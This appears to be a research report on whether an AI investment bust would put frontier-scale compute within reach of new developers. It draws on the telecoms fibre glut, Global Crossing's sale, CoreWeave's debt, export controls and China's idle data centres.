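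Several things could reduce the newcomer's gain. If the leaders cut spending by less, their training runs could still grow because chips would be much cheaper. Investors who had abandoned the leaders would probably not fund a start-up, so the newcomer would need its own profits or a patient owner. The leaders would also run fewer experiments, leaving fewer new methods for others to copy. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, efficiency gains could also slow.

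The market in autumn 2026 didn't fit either case. Some rental prices for compute had recently fallen, but Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing about fourfold a year.

### Starting from an open-weight model

A newcomer doesn't have to train everything itself, because open-weight models have often matched the best closed models within a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best of them. The lag may differ in other fields.

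This lag is shorter than the costs above would predict. Z.ai spent about $27 million on a year's final training runs, roughly an eighteenth of what Grok 4 cost. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 4 to 8 each year, Z.ai should be 17 to 25 months behind. The spending figure is from 2025, and Z.ai may have spent much more since. It could also have learned from stronger models, or the benchmarks might overstate its models' abilities. If followers can catch up this quickly on small budgets, the price of compute matters less to them than the table suggests.

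For many purposes, a newcomer can therefore download a model that is well under a year behind the frontier and spend its money adapting it. This works best at low and moderate cost. In Gundlach and colleagues' price data from November 2025, open-weight models made up most of the best choices in that range on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, while closed models had the lowest error rates. But newcomers' access depends on well-funded developers continuing to publish their models, and a collapse in investment could lead some of them to stop.

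### The case for wider access

One argument for making large models easier to train is that it would increase competition. Pilz and colleagues expect cheaper training to bring in more developers and a wider variety of products, especially once it is within reach of research groups and individuals, whose interests are broader than companies'. But they doubt it would weaken the leaders much. Smaller companies would face pressure to specialise, as some already have by beating GPT-4 in niches such as finance.

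Wider access would also help safety researchers outside the large laboratories. They could test how a training method affects a model's behaviour without a laboratory's permission, and Pilz and colleagues note that published parameters allow independent scrutiny. Much of this work doesn't require a frontier-scale run, so cheap compute could help even if the frontier kept moving away. However, publishing a model's parameters can't be undone, and it also helps people who want to misuse the model. Pilz and colleagues mention structured access as an alternative, in which outsiders study a model while its developer keeps control of the parameters, though researchers would then need the developer's cooperation again.

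The argument about power is harder to answer. Fogelson and colleagues argue that if there's no limit to how useful better AI can be, the companies or countries that can keep increasing their spending may be able to dictate how others use it. More developers near the frontier would reduce that power. But if investment continued during a glut, the leaders would move further ahead, so governments worried about concentration couldn't rely on cheap chips to solve the problem.

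Whether having more frontier developers would be safer depends on what kind of accident is most likely. If a single system pursuing unintended goals could cause a catastrophe, every additional developer adds to the risk. If well-behaved systems can protect against badly behaved ones, Fogelson and colleagues think that having many of them might help.

Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments oversee the largest developers first, because those developers will probably be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities. Governments could then prepare defences before others reach the same capabilities, though cheap compute would give them less time to do so.

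## Comparing with what earlier infrastructure busts left behind

In the calculations above, the newcomer did best when investment collapsed, leaving chips cheap and the leaders short of money. Investment collapsed this way in telecoms after 2000 and in cryptocurrency mining in 2018 and 2022. Both industries were left with equipment worth far less than it had cost, so their histories suggest who ends up with such equipment and how long that takes.

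### Fibre after the telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, thin strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. NYU Stern's *Letter from the Dean* estimates that they spent about $30 billion on 90 million miles of fibre, most of it "dark", meaning that no light was being sent through it. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre grew about fivefold, and new equipment let each strand carry about a hundred times as much data. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew only about fourfold.

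Bandwidth prices fell quickly. In June 2001, Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported Morgan Stanley's estimate that prices could fall 60% that year, after a similar fall the year before. Two such falls would leave prices at 16% of their starting level. IDT, an international phone company, said that the price of a ten-year contract for a line carrying nearly 600 calls at once had dropped from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. Carriers argued that only lit fibre should count as supply. Chips in a warehouse likewise don't count as computing power.

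Much of the dark fibre also didn't reach customers. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) quotes a provider that had stopped going from building to building to connect them to its cables. At the prices of the time, the work could have taken many years to pay for itself.

The Los Angeles Times (April 2002) expected the glut to last five years or more on the routes with the most investment, such as those between the United States and Europe. Four years later, Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006) reported that long-distance carriers were starting to use capacity that had been idle for years. The new demand came mainly from households signing up for broadband and internet telephony. Some companies had bought fibre cheaply while it was unused, according to Techdirt's *Expensive Dark Fiber Becoming Cheap Lit Fiber* (2006).

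Google was one of the companies looking for dark fibre, and in January 2005 it advertised for someone to negotiate contracts for a global network. It was new to telecoms but had plenty of cash, having listed on the stock market five months earlier. Start-ups gained by buying finished bandwidth at the new, lower prices. YouTube, founded in 2005, could host people's videos without charging them, and Netflix started streaming films in 2007.

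Bankruptcy helped to keep those prices low. More than 60 telecoms companies failed between 2001 and 2003, according to TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*. In Capacity Media's *Global Crossing*, Erik Kreifeldt of the research firm TeleGeography says that the restructurings wiped out the original cost of building the networks. An owner who had paid a tenth of that cost could make money at prices that had ruined the first owner. Even so, miles of cable from the 1990s are still unused, according to Communications of the ACM, although many companies are laying new fibre.

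### The sale of Global Crossing

Global Crossing, founded in Bermuda in 1997, built one of the largest of these networks, with more than 100,000 miles of fibre in 27 countries. Lightwave's *Global Crossing accepts USD500m bid from Hutchison and ST Telemedia* (2002) puts the network's cost at $7 billion, while Light Reading's *Global Crossing Moves Along* estimates nearly $4 billion from the company's filings. The company's market value peaked at about $50 billion. It filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002, owing $12.4 billion.

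That May, Hutchison Whampoa and Singapore Technologies Telemedia (ST Telemedia) offered $750 million for 79% of the reorganised business. The Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing controlled Hutchison Whampoa, and the government of Singapore indirectly owned ST Telemedia. The creditors rejected the offer as too low. More than 60 firms had shown interest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing to Be Sold at Bargain-Basement Price*. But CBS News' *Global Crossing Settles For Less* reports that only three made credible bids, and that the continuing collapse of the business had frightened bidders.

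On 9 August the creditors accepted $250 million from the same two companies for 61.5% of the shares. This valued all the shares at about $410 million, less than half the roughly $950 million implied by the May offer under three months earlier. Including the $200 million of new debt that the company would owe its creditors, the deal valued the business at 9% to 15% of what the network had cost. The creditors also got $300 million in cash and the remaining shares. They recovered roughly five cents for each dollar they were owed, and the old shareholders got nothing.

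The sale still needed US government approval. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. As the law firm WilmerHale (2003) explained, the president can block a purchase on credible evidence that foreign control might threaten national security.

Security officials objected to Hutchison's ties to China. Hutchison offered to distance itself from Global Crossing's daily operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hutchison May Drop Its Deal for Global*, but it withdrew on 30 April 2003. Light Reading's *STT Grabs Hutch's GlobalX Stake* reports that ST Telemedia took over Hutchison's half of the purchase, raising its investment from $125 million to $250 million. IDT had announced a rival bid in February, arguing that the sale to the Asian companies raised national security issues, according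 to Converge Digest. A security review can therefore also help a competing bidder.

In *Presidential Letter*, President George W. Bush (2003) told Congress on 19 September that he had decided not to block ST Telemedia's investment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American telecoms companies, approved it on 8 October. Global Crossing emerged from bankruptcy on 9 December (Lightwave, *Global Crossing emerges from Chapter 11*, 2003), 16 months after its creditors accepted the offer and more than 22 months after it filed.

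The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2003) made approval conditional on a security agreement with the FBI and the departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security. ST Telemedia could nominate eight of the ten directors, but half of its nominees had to be independent US citizens with security clearances. The text of the agreement, which follows the FCC's *Organizational Charts* for the new company, set these further terms:

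- The company had to keep its American network equipment and the records of its American customers in the United States.
- American communications had to pass through a site in the country where the authorities could carry out lawful surveillance.
- An outside firm had to screen staff with access to sensitive systems.
- Foreign governments could get communications or customer data only with the consent of the Justice Department or an American court.

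Global Crossing's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2003), estimates that complying with these terms would cost $6.5 million in 2004 and $2.5 million a year after that, which is small compared with the purchase price. The delay probably mattered more to the buyers. None of the terms restricted who could buy bandwidth from the network.

Global Crossing's Asian subsidiary filed for bankruptcy separately in November 2002, and a consortium that included China Netcom, a Chinese state-owned carrier, bought almost all of its assets in March 2003. Seven weeks later, Hutchison gave up trying to buy the rest of Global Crossing's network after American officials had objected to Hutchison's links with China.

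Neither buyer was a start-up. ST Telemedia already controlled Indonesia's dominant telecoms company and about half of a large Singaporean one. Level 3, which bought Global Crossing in 2011, was a competitor that had survived the bust.

### From mining cryptocurrency to renting out AI chips

Ethereum miners earned cryptocurrency by running graphics chips around the clock. Their income depended on the coin's price, which fell from about $1,400 in January 2018 to under $100 that December. That income ended in September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, a change called the Merge. Miners then had to sell their chips or find other uses for them.

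CoreWeave is the best-known company to have made that change. According to the *Prospectus* for its March 2025 initial public offering, it was formed as The Atlantic Crypto Corporation in September 2017 and became CoreWeave in December 2019. The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025) places the company's move to AI after the Merge. But the company changed its name almost three years before the Merge, so it had probably begun looking for other business after the 2018 crash.

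CoreWeave's revenue grew from $15.8 million in 2022 to $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024. Leftover mining chips can't account for that growth, because most were consumer models with little memory and no fast network between them. CoreWeave was among the first companies to offer large clusters of H100s. By the end of 2024 it was running more than 250,000 chips and had raised over $14.5 billion in debt and equity. Its founders may have learned from mining how to run large numbers of chips, but the company used borrowed money to buy most of its chips that AI companies wanted.

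CoreWeave was a newcomer, so this bust helped create a new supplier of compute, but its customers were mostly large companies. Microsoft accounted for 62% of its revenue in 2024, and its two biggest customers together accounted for 77%.

Bitcoin miners' sites have buildings and large grid connections that can be reused for AI, but their machines can't be, because the chips can only mine. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, later agreed to house CoreWeave's chips for 12 years. Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* (2025) values the contract at $10.2 billion, or about $850 million a year. CoreWeave's prospectus lists more than 500 megawatts of capacity from Core Scientific, about four times the average power needed to train Grok 4. IREN, now a neocloud, also started as a bitcoin miner.

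These sites were not cheap for CoreWeave to rent, because AI companies were competing for power by the time it needed them. Much of the gain went to the miners that had kept their grid connections.

### What a delay costs

Fibre from 1999 was still useful in 2006 because the glass lasts for decades and uses no electricity while unused. Global Crossing's equipment sent 2.5 or 10 gigabits a second on each wavelength, or colour, of light, and many wavelengths could share one strand. Owners can raise a fibre's capacity without digging it up by replacing the equipment at each end, so that it carries more wavelengths or more data on each one.

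An H100's peak speed is fixed, although better software can raise its utilisation. It is also expensive to run. Even someone who got H100s for free would pay 10 to 25 cents an hour to power each one. At some point a new chip does the same work for less than the old one's electricity costs.

The table shows how delays as long as those in the telecoms bust would affect a cluster that started out just big enough for a frontier-scale run. It uses two rates from earlier sections: AI hardware loses about 28% of its value a year, and frontier training compute grows fivefold a year.

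| Delay in the telecoms bust | Length | Chip value left | Cluster's capacity compared with a frontier run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Global Crossing's accepted offer to the end of its bankruptcy | 16 months | 65% | 12% |
| Its bankruptcy filing to the end of its bankruptcy | 22 months | 55% | 5% |
| Expected glut between the United States and Europe | 5 years | 19% | 0.03% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for a bust, because a collapse in investment would slow the growth of frontier runs. If growth stopped, the cluster would still be frontier-scale after five years. Old H100s also held their value better than this in 2026. Chips don't have to sit idle during a bankruptcy, since an operator can keep serving its customers, as Global Crossing did. But if a newcomer has to wait two years for a sale to close, the cluster may no longer be big enough to train a frontier model.

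### Which parts of the comparison hold

Buildings and grid connections are the closest equivalent to fibre. They outlast several generations of chips, and buying a failed operator's site could save years of waiting for a new grid connection. But less of the original investment would survive than in telecoms, because servers account for more than half the cost of owning an AI data centre, and someone buying the site five years later would probably have to replace them.

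An AI bust would probably also let new owners buy data centres cheaply. A company that bought one for a tenth of its original cost could undercut competitors still paying for theirs, as the new owners of fibre networks did. It couldn't cut prices as far, though, because electricity is a much larger part of the cost of running chips than of running fibre.

Start-ups would benefit less from cheap compute than they did from cheap bandwidth. YouTube could buy bandwidth in small amounts and add more as its audience grew. AI start-ups could buy compute the same way to run models or adapt open-weight ones, without owning a data centre. But if a failed operator sold a cluster big enough for a frontier-scale training run, a newcomer would have to outbid companies with far more cash to get it.

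Companies that survive the bust may be among those bidders. Global Crossing complained in its annual report that some competitors were new companies that had bought other firms' networks at large discounts. NYU Stern compares the fibre bust with the early telegraph industry, which also overbuilt, cut prices and went through bankruptcies before the remaining companies consolidated.

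## Tracing who would acquire the data centres of failed operators

CoreWeave grew out of the bust in cryptocurrency mining, and by autumn 2026 it was the neocloud whose possible failure worried investors most. The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* reports that some investors compared it with WeWork, the troubled company that took long leases on office buildings and rented out the space for shorter periods. CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more, fills them with chips bought largely with borrowed money, and rents them to customers such as Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI for a few years at a time. If the customers leave, CoreWeave still owes its landlords and lenders. The company rejects the comparison and says its complex financing "reflects discipline".

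### How a neocloud borrows

CoreWeave usually starts with a signed customer contract. It then sets up a separate company for the deal, which borrows most of the price of the chips, using the chips and the contract income as collateral. The customer's payments go into a separate account, and the lenders receive their interest and principal before any money reaches CoreWeave. KSL's *Private credit roundup* lists the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar among the leading lenders, starting with a $2.3 billion facility in 2023.

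The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared seven of these loans in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*. They finance 60% to 90% of the equipment, at interest rates 2.25 to 13 percentage points above the benchmark. The parent has to raise the rest, and it has sold unsecured bonds, which give their holders no claim on any particular chips.

CoreWeave's borrowing shows how much a loan's security can affect its yield. In late November the parent's bonds due in 2031 yielded 18%, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*. The banks were discussing less than half that yield, 7% to 7.5%, on a new loan secured by chips for Meta, because investors could rely on Meta's payments instead of CoreWeave's. CoreWeave borrowed $4.35 billion for six years in early December, and 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价*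 (2026) reports that investors placed orders for more than $10 billion.

Lenders have less protection when the loan lasts longer than the customer contract. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes a $2.6 billion loan with that mismatch. If a borrower financed 70% of the chips' price with such a loan and repaid it evenly over five years, it would still owe 28% of the original price when the contract ended after three. Chips that lost 28% of their value each year would then be worth 37% of the original price, enough to repay the lenders. If a glut halved their resale price, they would be worth only 19%, too little to cover the debt.

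Feeley argues in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (2026) that chips pledged as collateral have lost value faster than borrowers have repaid their loans. His evidence is the fall in SemiAnalysis's H100 composite up to October 2025. Rents have risen since, and customer contracts fix much of a deal's income. His argument therefore applies mainly to loans backed by weak or short contracts.

### CoreWeave's finances in autumn 2026

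CoreWeave had $47.5 billion of debt at the end of September, with almost $11 billion of it due in 2027, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes. Its third-quarter operating profit was $207 million, but its net interest expense was $846 million. In the first nine months of the year it spent $23.6 billion in cash on property and equipment, while its operations brought in $5.6 billion.

The separate companies don't protect the parent from most of this debt. Protos reports that lenders could pursue the parent for $41.6 billion but not for another $5.2 billion. The parent guarantees six of the seven deal loans, though one of those guarantees covers only one of the loan's two borrowers. If a deal's income doesn't cover a guaranteed loan, the parent has to make up the difference. If the parent fails, its bondholders still rank behind each deal's lenders.

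The cost of insuring CoreWeave's bonds gives a rough measure of how likely investors think a default is. If the insurance costs a fraction *s* of the debt each year and bondholders would recover a fraction *R* after a default, then

odds of default within five years ≈ 1 − e^(−5s ÷ (1 − R)).

In mid-October the insurance cost about 12% a year. With the usual assumption that bondholders recover 40%, this implies a 63% chance of default, close to the figures reported at the time. On 25 November the price implied a chance of more than 70%.

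These odds aren't a forecast, partly because they depend on the assumed recovery rate. At the October price, assuming a recovery of 60% would raise them to 78%. Sellers of insurance also charge extra for taking the risk, which makes default look more likely than they think it is. Prices can also change quickly, and in the week of the Meta loan the annual cost of insurance fell by more than two percentage points, though it was still over twice its June level.

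CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in a memo that the company's backlog, the revenue customers have committed to pay, more than covered its debts, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps*. The backlog reached $132.5 billion at the end of September, and Deutsche Bank estimated in October that about two-thirds of it came from customers with investment-grade credit ratings. CoreWeave also had $5.7 billion of unused credit and was meeting all of its lenders' financial conditions.

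But CoreWeave can collect the backlog only by delivering the compute, and that will require many chips it hasn't bought yet. Analysts expect it to spend about $46 billion in 2027. The company plans to pay for most of its investment with deal loans, customer prepayments, credit from suppliers and its own cash flow, without selling more unsecured bonds at current yields. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of the principal due in 2027 falls outside the deal loans, which leaves the parent to repay $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion.

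According to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*, Nvidia has promised that until April 2032 it will buy any capacity CoreWeave can't sell, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was "optimistic" that this wouldn't be necessary. In 2025, CoreWeave put the agreement's initial value at $6.3 billion, about an eighth of its debt in September 2026. The agreement would help keep chips in use after a customer left, but it wouldn't repay CoreWeave's bonds, and CoreWeave would need enough money to keep its data centres running.

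### Forecasts for the other neoclouds

Gartner, a research firm, expects more than 80% of neoclouds to "cease independent operations" by the end of the decade. It estimates that data centre operators will need $8.5 trillion to cover their costs through 2030, while businesses and consumers will spend only $3.6 trillion on AI. Hyperscalers can cover losses with profits from their other businesses, but most neoclouds can't.

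The gap between those two figures may overstate the eventual losses, because some of the buildings and chips will still earn money after 2030. Gartner's 80% forecast covers healthy neoclouds that sell themselves to larger companies as well as those that go bankrupt.

Elon Musk made a similar prediction in October. He said lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial income from sources other than AI data centres, and that few of the more than 200 neoclouds would survive. Hindustan Times' *Neocloud stocks fall as Elon Musk warns* notes that his company SpaceX competes with neoclouds. The Meta loan suggests he exaggerated, since a neocloud with a strong enough customer could still borrow.

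Executives at Nvidia, Nebius and IREN told CNBC that demand was strong, and Huang described the problem as a shortage of capital. They all profit from the boom, but rents rose for most of 2026, which supports their account. If they are right, failures would mostly change who owns the chips and leave few idle. John Lloyd of the asset manager Janus Henderson adds that a shortage of finance makes existing data centres more valuable, because fewer new ones will compete with them.

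### What happens to the chips after a default

An operator in trouble can go through several stages, and its customers may not notice the early ones:

| Stage | What happens | Who uses the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cash trap | The lenders stop the deal's spare income from going to the parent | The old customer |
| Default | The lenders renegotiate the loan or demand repayment | The old customer, if someone still pays for power and staff |
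| Lenders take control | The lenders take over the company that holds the deal and appoint an operator | Usually the old customer, because its payments are valuable to the lenders |
| Sale as a going concern | A buyer takes the chips together with the leases and contracts | The old customer, unless the buyer leaves its contract out |
| Sale in pieces | Different buyers take the chips, the leases and the power connections | New customers, once the chips are running again |

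Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *CoreWeave* that a serious breach of the customer contract triggers the cash trap in four of CoreWeave's loans. The parent company's bankruptcy also triggers it in one of the four, an $8.5 billion loan reportedly secured on Meta contracts. Meta could then keep using the chips while its payments went to the lenders.

A large American company that can't pay its debts would probably file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which stops most creditors from seizing its assets while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. The company can keep a contract, transfer it to a buyer or reject it, with the court's permission. Customers generally can't cancel just because their supplier has filed. But if the company rejects a customer's contract, the customer loses its compute and becomes an unsecured creditor.

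Market rents therefore affect whether the old customer stays. If rents are well above the contract price, the bankrupt company or its buyer may want to reject the contract and rent the chips to someone else. If rents are well below it, the customer will look for a way to end the contract, and delays can provide one. For example, OpenAI can cancel an order with CoreWeave after outside events have held up delivery for 30 days, and reclaim any prepaid fees that CoreWeave hasn't yet earned.

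The cryptocurrency miner NFN8 kept most of its machines with Core Scientific, which ended the hosting contract in mid-2023 while in bankruptcy. ServerNews' *«Прогоревший» криптомайнер* reports that NFN8 was left with thousands of machines that it couldn't immediately install elsewhere. NFN8 has since filed for bankruptcy too, mainly because of a fire at another site.

Chips and buildings often have different owners, which complicates a sale. CoreWeave will install the chips from the Meta loan at a data centre in Dalton, Georgia, that it operates with Core Scientific. Whitcombe explains in *Core Scientific $1.125 billion AI data center loan* that Core Scientific borrowed $925 million from its own lenders in November to build more capacity. Anyone who took over the chips would have to agree terms with the landlord or move thousands of servers to another site with enough power. Lenders who want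 their money back quickly have good reason to leave the chips where they are and keep the customer.

### Failures and forced sales so far

No forced sale of a large AI chip fleet appears to have taken place between the start of 2025 and early December 2026. The closest case involved two Texas sites belonging to Poolin, a cryptocurrency miner that filed for bankruptcy in July 2026. The opening bids, which sellers in bankruptcy auctions often agree in advance to set a minimum price, came to $52 million for the two sites. Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner that now builds AI data centres, won with an offer of $140 million. The Block's *Hut 8 wins bidding for Poolin’s Texas data centers* (2026) reports that the sale still needed the court's approval in late September.

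The reserve bids for the two sites totalled $137 million, and the larger bid came from a company acting for Fluidstack, an AI infrastructure supplier. Poolin had stopped mining there, so the bidders were presumably paying for the land, buildings and power. This fits Feeley's argument that most of the value in a neocloud's restructuring would be in sites with a working power supply, and that companies with strong credit would buy them. But the sites had no AI chips for a newcomer to train on.

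Firmus, an Australian neocloud, is under strain but hasn't failed. HeadTopics' *Firmus faces $450,000 daily debt as Nvidia return offers possible rescue* reports that it borrowed $1.2 billion from lenders led by Blackstone at about 9% interest and then had to abandon its stock market listing. It has customer contracts worth $19.4 billion over five years, but needs much more money to build the data centres required to fulfil them. Its founders have pledged all their shares as security, so the lenders could own a large part of the company if it defaults. Nvidia has also promised to buy unsold computing power from Firmus.

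### Where SpaceX's spare clusters went

SpaceX offers better evidence about large clusters, although it isn't in distress. Its subsidiary xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis to train its own models, then leased it to Anthropic. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.6 billion in its latest quarter, mostly from renting compute to Anthropic, Google and others, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans*. If rent made up half of that, SpaceX's tenants together paid over $40 million a day. A newcomer with $50 million for a final training run could have paid that much rent for little more than a day.

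The 50,000 H200s that SpaceX was trying to rent out in November would also be too expensive for most newcomers. At the asking price of about $5 per GPU-hour, renting all of them for a year would cost $2.2 billion, and a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost $1.2 billion.

SpaceX leases some of its chips from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo. Each quarter it pays a twentieth of their financed cost plus interest, and it reportedly has to pay even if the equipment fails. An operator with fixed bills like these loses money every day a cluster sits idle, so it has a strong reason to prefer a tenant that can take the whole cluster. A bankrupt neocloud's lenders would have the same reason to prefer one, though they might accept smaller tenants if no large one came forward.

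### Which buyers could take over

This ranking applies to a large American data centre with its chips still installed. It is based on judgement because no such sale has happened yet.

| Rank | Buyer | Cash | Power contracts | Legal permission |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hyperscalers | Large profits from other businesses | Many sites, but they need more power | Possible merger review |
| 2 | Investment funds | Large, and lenders can bid with the debt they are owed | Few, so they would take over the seller's | Easy for American funds |
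| 3 | Laboratories | Large sums, mostly committed to other compute | Mostly through landlords and cloud companies | Easy for a lease, possible merger review for a purchase |
| 4 | Nvidia | Very large | Few | Probably a difficult merger review |
| 5 | Foreign states | Large in some cases | Few in the United States | Security review, and export licences to move chips to some countries |
| 6 | Small firms | Little | Few | Easy for American firms |

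Hyperscalers are the most likely buyers, partly because they need the power. Amazon has billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in warehouses because it can't build and power data centres fast enough to use them. It might want a failed operator's site more than the chips inside. Microsoft and Meta already use CoreWeave's data centres, so either could buy a site to protect its supply. Regulators might object to a hyperscaler buying a competitor, but American merger policy makes some allowance for a failing company with no other suitable buyer.

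Investment funds might end up owning data centres without planning to. Secured lenders can usually bid the debt they are owed instead of cash at a bankruptcy auction, so Blackstone or Magnetar could outbid others for chips they had financed. Direct-lending funds also have new money to invest, having raised $129 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up 35% from a year earlier. Funds that took over a data centre would still need someone to run it, and would probably rent it to a hyperscaler or a laboratory.

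Laboratories could therefore gain much of the compute by renting it, without buying the data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI already rent most of their compute, and leasing lets them move to newer chips later. SpaceX is an exception because it includes a laboratory but also owns sites and rents out compute.

Nvidia might buy failed operators' data centres to stop many second-hand chips from undercutting its new ones. But it would then be competing with its own customers, and senators from both parties were already criticising it for failing to stop chips being smuggled into China.

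Small firms would do best if a sale broke up a cluster, because they could then buy a few racks of servers or take over a short lease to adapt open-weight models. But breaking up the cluster would remove the fast network that made it suitable for a frontier-scale run.

### Legal limits on resale

An American company can buy chips already in the United States and use them there without an export licence, but it may need one to ship them abroad. US rules adopted in October 2023 control exports of AI chips according to their total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of each number in bits. The main threshold is 4,800. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

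Sending such a chip to China requires a licence, as does supplying one, even in a third country, to a company whose head office or parent's head office is in China. The rules also cover a change of user within a foreign country. For example, a lender that took over a data centre in Malaysia would need American permission to sell its H100s to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company, even if the chips stayed in the same building.

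After the United States closed the rental loophole in November, billions of dollars of loans tied to Chinese firms went on hold. Lenders to data centres abroad that depended on Chinese tenants may now have to find new tenants, perhaps at much lower rents. This could lead to forced sales in South-East Asia even if American neoclouds recover.

Foreign buyers of American data centres also have to consider the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviewed the sale of Global Crossing. It can review foreign takeovers of American businesses, and some smaller foreign stakes in businesses with sensitive technology or infrastructure. A Gulf state's fund that bought a bankrupt neocloud would probably need its approval. A fund that bought only the servers might not, because servers alone aren't a business, but it would need to check the export rules before shipping them home. A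 fund that rented compute would not be making a purchase for the committee to review.

The committee can also review foreign lenders. It doesn't normally treat a loan as a takeover, but it can step in when a default is about to give the lender control of an American business. Other countries have their own rules. Britain, for example, requires a buyer to notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive sectors, including AI and data infrastructure.

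Export rules are harder to enforce once chips have changed hands several times. WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing* reports that Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that it was difficult, if not impossible, to tell exactly where Nvidia's chips end up. A data centre sold whole has one new owner at a known address, but if the lenders sell it in pieces, dozens of buyers may each resell some of the servers, and officials would have to trace every sale.

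## Judging what governments would gain, and what China's idle data centres show

Foreign governments would face legal obstacles to buying a failed American data centre, but they can also build at home or rent chips in a third country. China has done both. Its local governments backed many data centres that then stood mostly idle, so China is a good test of whether a state with spare compute can use it to train frontier-scale models.

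### The idle data centres of 2025

Signs of a glut appeared as early as October 2024, when The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reported that many data centres lacked customers. It also cited a state research centre's finding that privately held servers used less than 5% of their processing capacity. That figure is for ordinary central processors, so it doesn't show how many AI chips were idle.

Two reports in 2025 made the glut widely known. In March, MIT Technology Review repeated claims in the Chinese press that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* summarises the magazine's other findings, which were that state and private investors built hundreds of data centres in 2023 and 2024, that the market for renting chips then collapsed, and that many sites were out of date before they were fully running.

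Four sources told Reuters in July that around 20% to 30% of capacity was in use (Malay Mail, 2025). This agrees with the figure from March, but both are informal estimates, and the sources may have been repeating each other. It's also unclear whether "in use" means that customers had rented the chips or that the chips were running computations.

Reuters also reviewed procurement documents, which are firmer evidence. State investment in these data centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion yuan (about $3.4 billion) in 2024. Cancellations also rose, from 11 projects in 2023 to more than 100 in the following 18 months. At $40,000 per installed H100, the 2024 investment would pay for about 86,000 chips, fewer than xAI used for Grok 4, and the money was spread across many sites. The documents may not cover all the spending, but a boom in the number of data centres can still be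 small compared with one frontier-scale cluster.

Several factors left data centres in China idle. In 2022 the central government started the Eastern Data, Western Computing programme, which encouraged construction in the west of the country, where energy is cheaper. Local governments and investors expected public bodies and state-owned firms to become customers, so they built without checking demand, according to a project manager at a server supplier. Many western sites missed the programme's target of a 20-millisecond delay, which made them unattractive for services that must respond quickly. Some centres had Nvidia chips and others had Huawei's Ascend chips, which need different software.

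Distance matters less for training, because no user is waiting for an answer. The remote locations therefore help explain why these sites couldn't sell inference, but not why laboratories didn't train models there. The size of the sites and the type of chips probably mattered more to the laboratories.

### The plan to sell the surplus

The state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission, responded by reviewing new projects and barring local governments from small ones. It also wanted each new site to have a purchase agreement and a minimum level of use.

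The industry ministry worked with the three state telecoms companies on a network that would sell the existing sites' spare capacity through a national cloud service. Chen Yili, of a think tank affiliated to the ministry, said customers would only have to specify how much computing and network capacity they needed, without worrying about which chips they got. The goal was standard connections between public data centres across the country by 2028. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes what appears to be the same plan, the National Integrated Computing Network, and criticises China's inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies.

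Such a network could help a small customer find a few servers. It would help much less with a training run, because a shared booking system doesn't give distant chips the fast connections that training needs. Developers also have to adapt their training software to particular chips, so it matters which ones they rent. In September 2026 the target date was still more than a year away, and the network had evidently not ended the shortage of the chips that customers wanted most.

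### A shortage beside the surplus

That month, the highest rent in SMM's index for an eight-chip H100 server reached 87,000 yuan a month for the first time. One customer offered 90,000 yuan per server for 16 of them, 27% more than the price in a similar request in July. The customer would accept servers anywhere in the country, or ten H200 servers instead. The customer who offered 100,000 yuan and got nothing was looking for the same kind of hardware.

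Servers with Huawei's 910B chips were on offer for about 20,000 yuan a month, a quarter of the average H100 rent. SMM concluded that deals now depended more on availability than on price. If customers were willing to use H100s anywhere and still couldn't find them, few H100s in remote data centres can have been available. Any capacity still idle probably consisted of older or Chinese-made chips, or sites that weren't ready to use.

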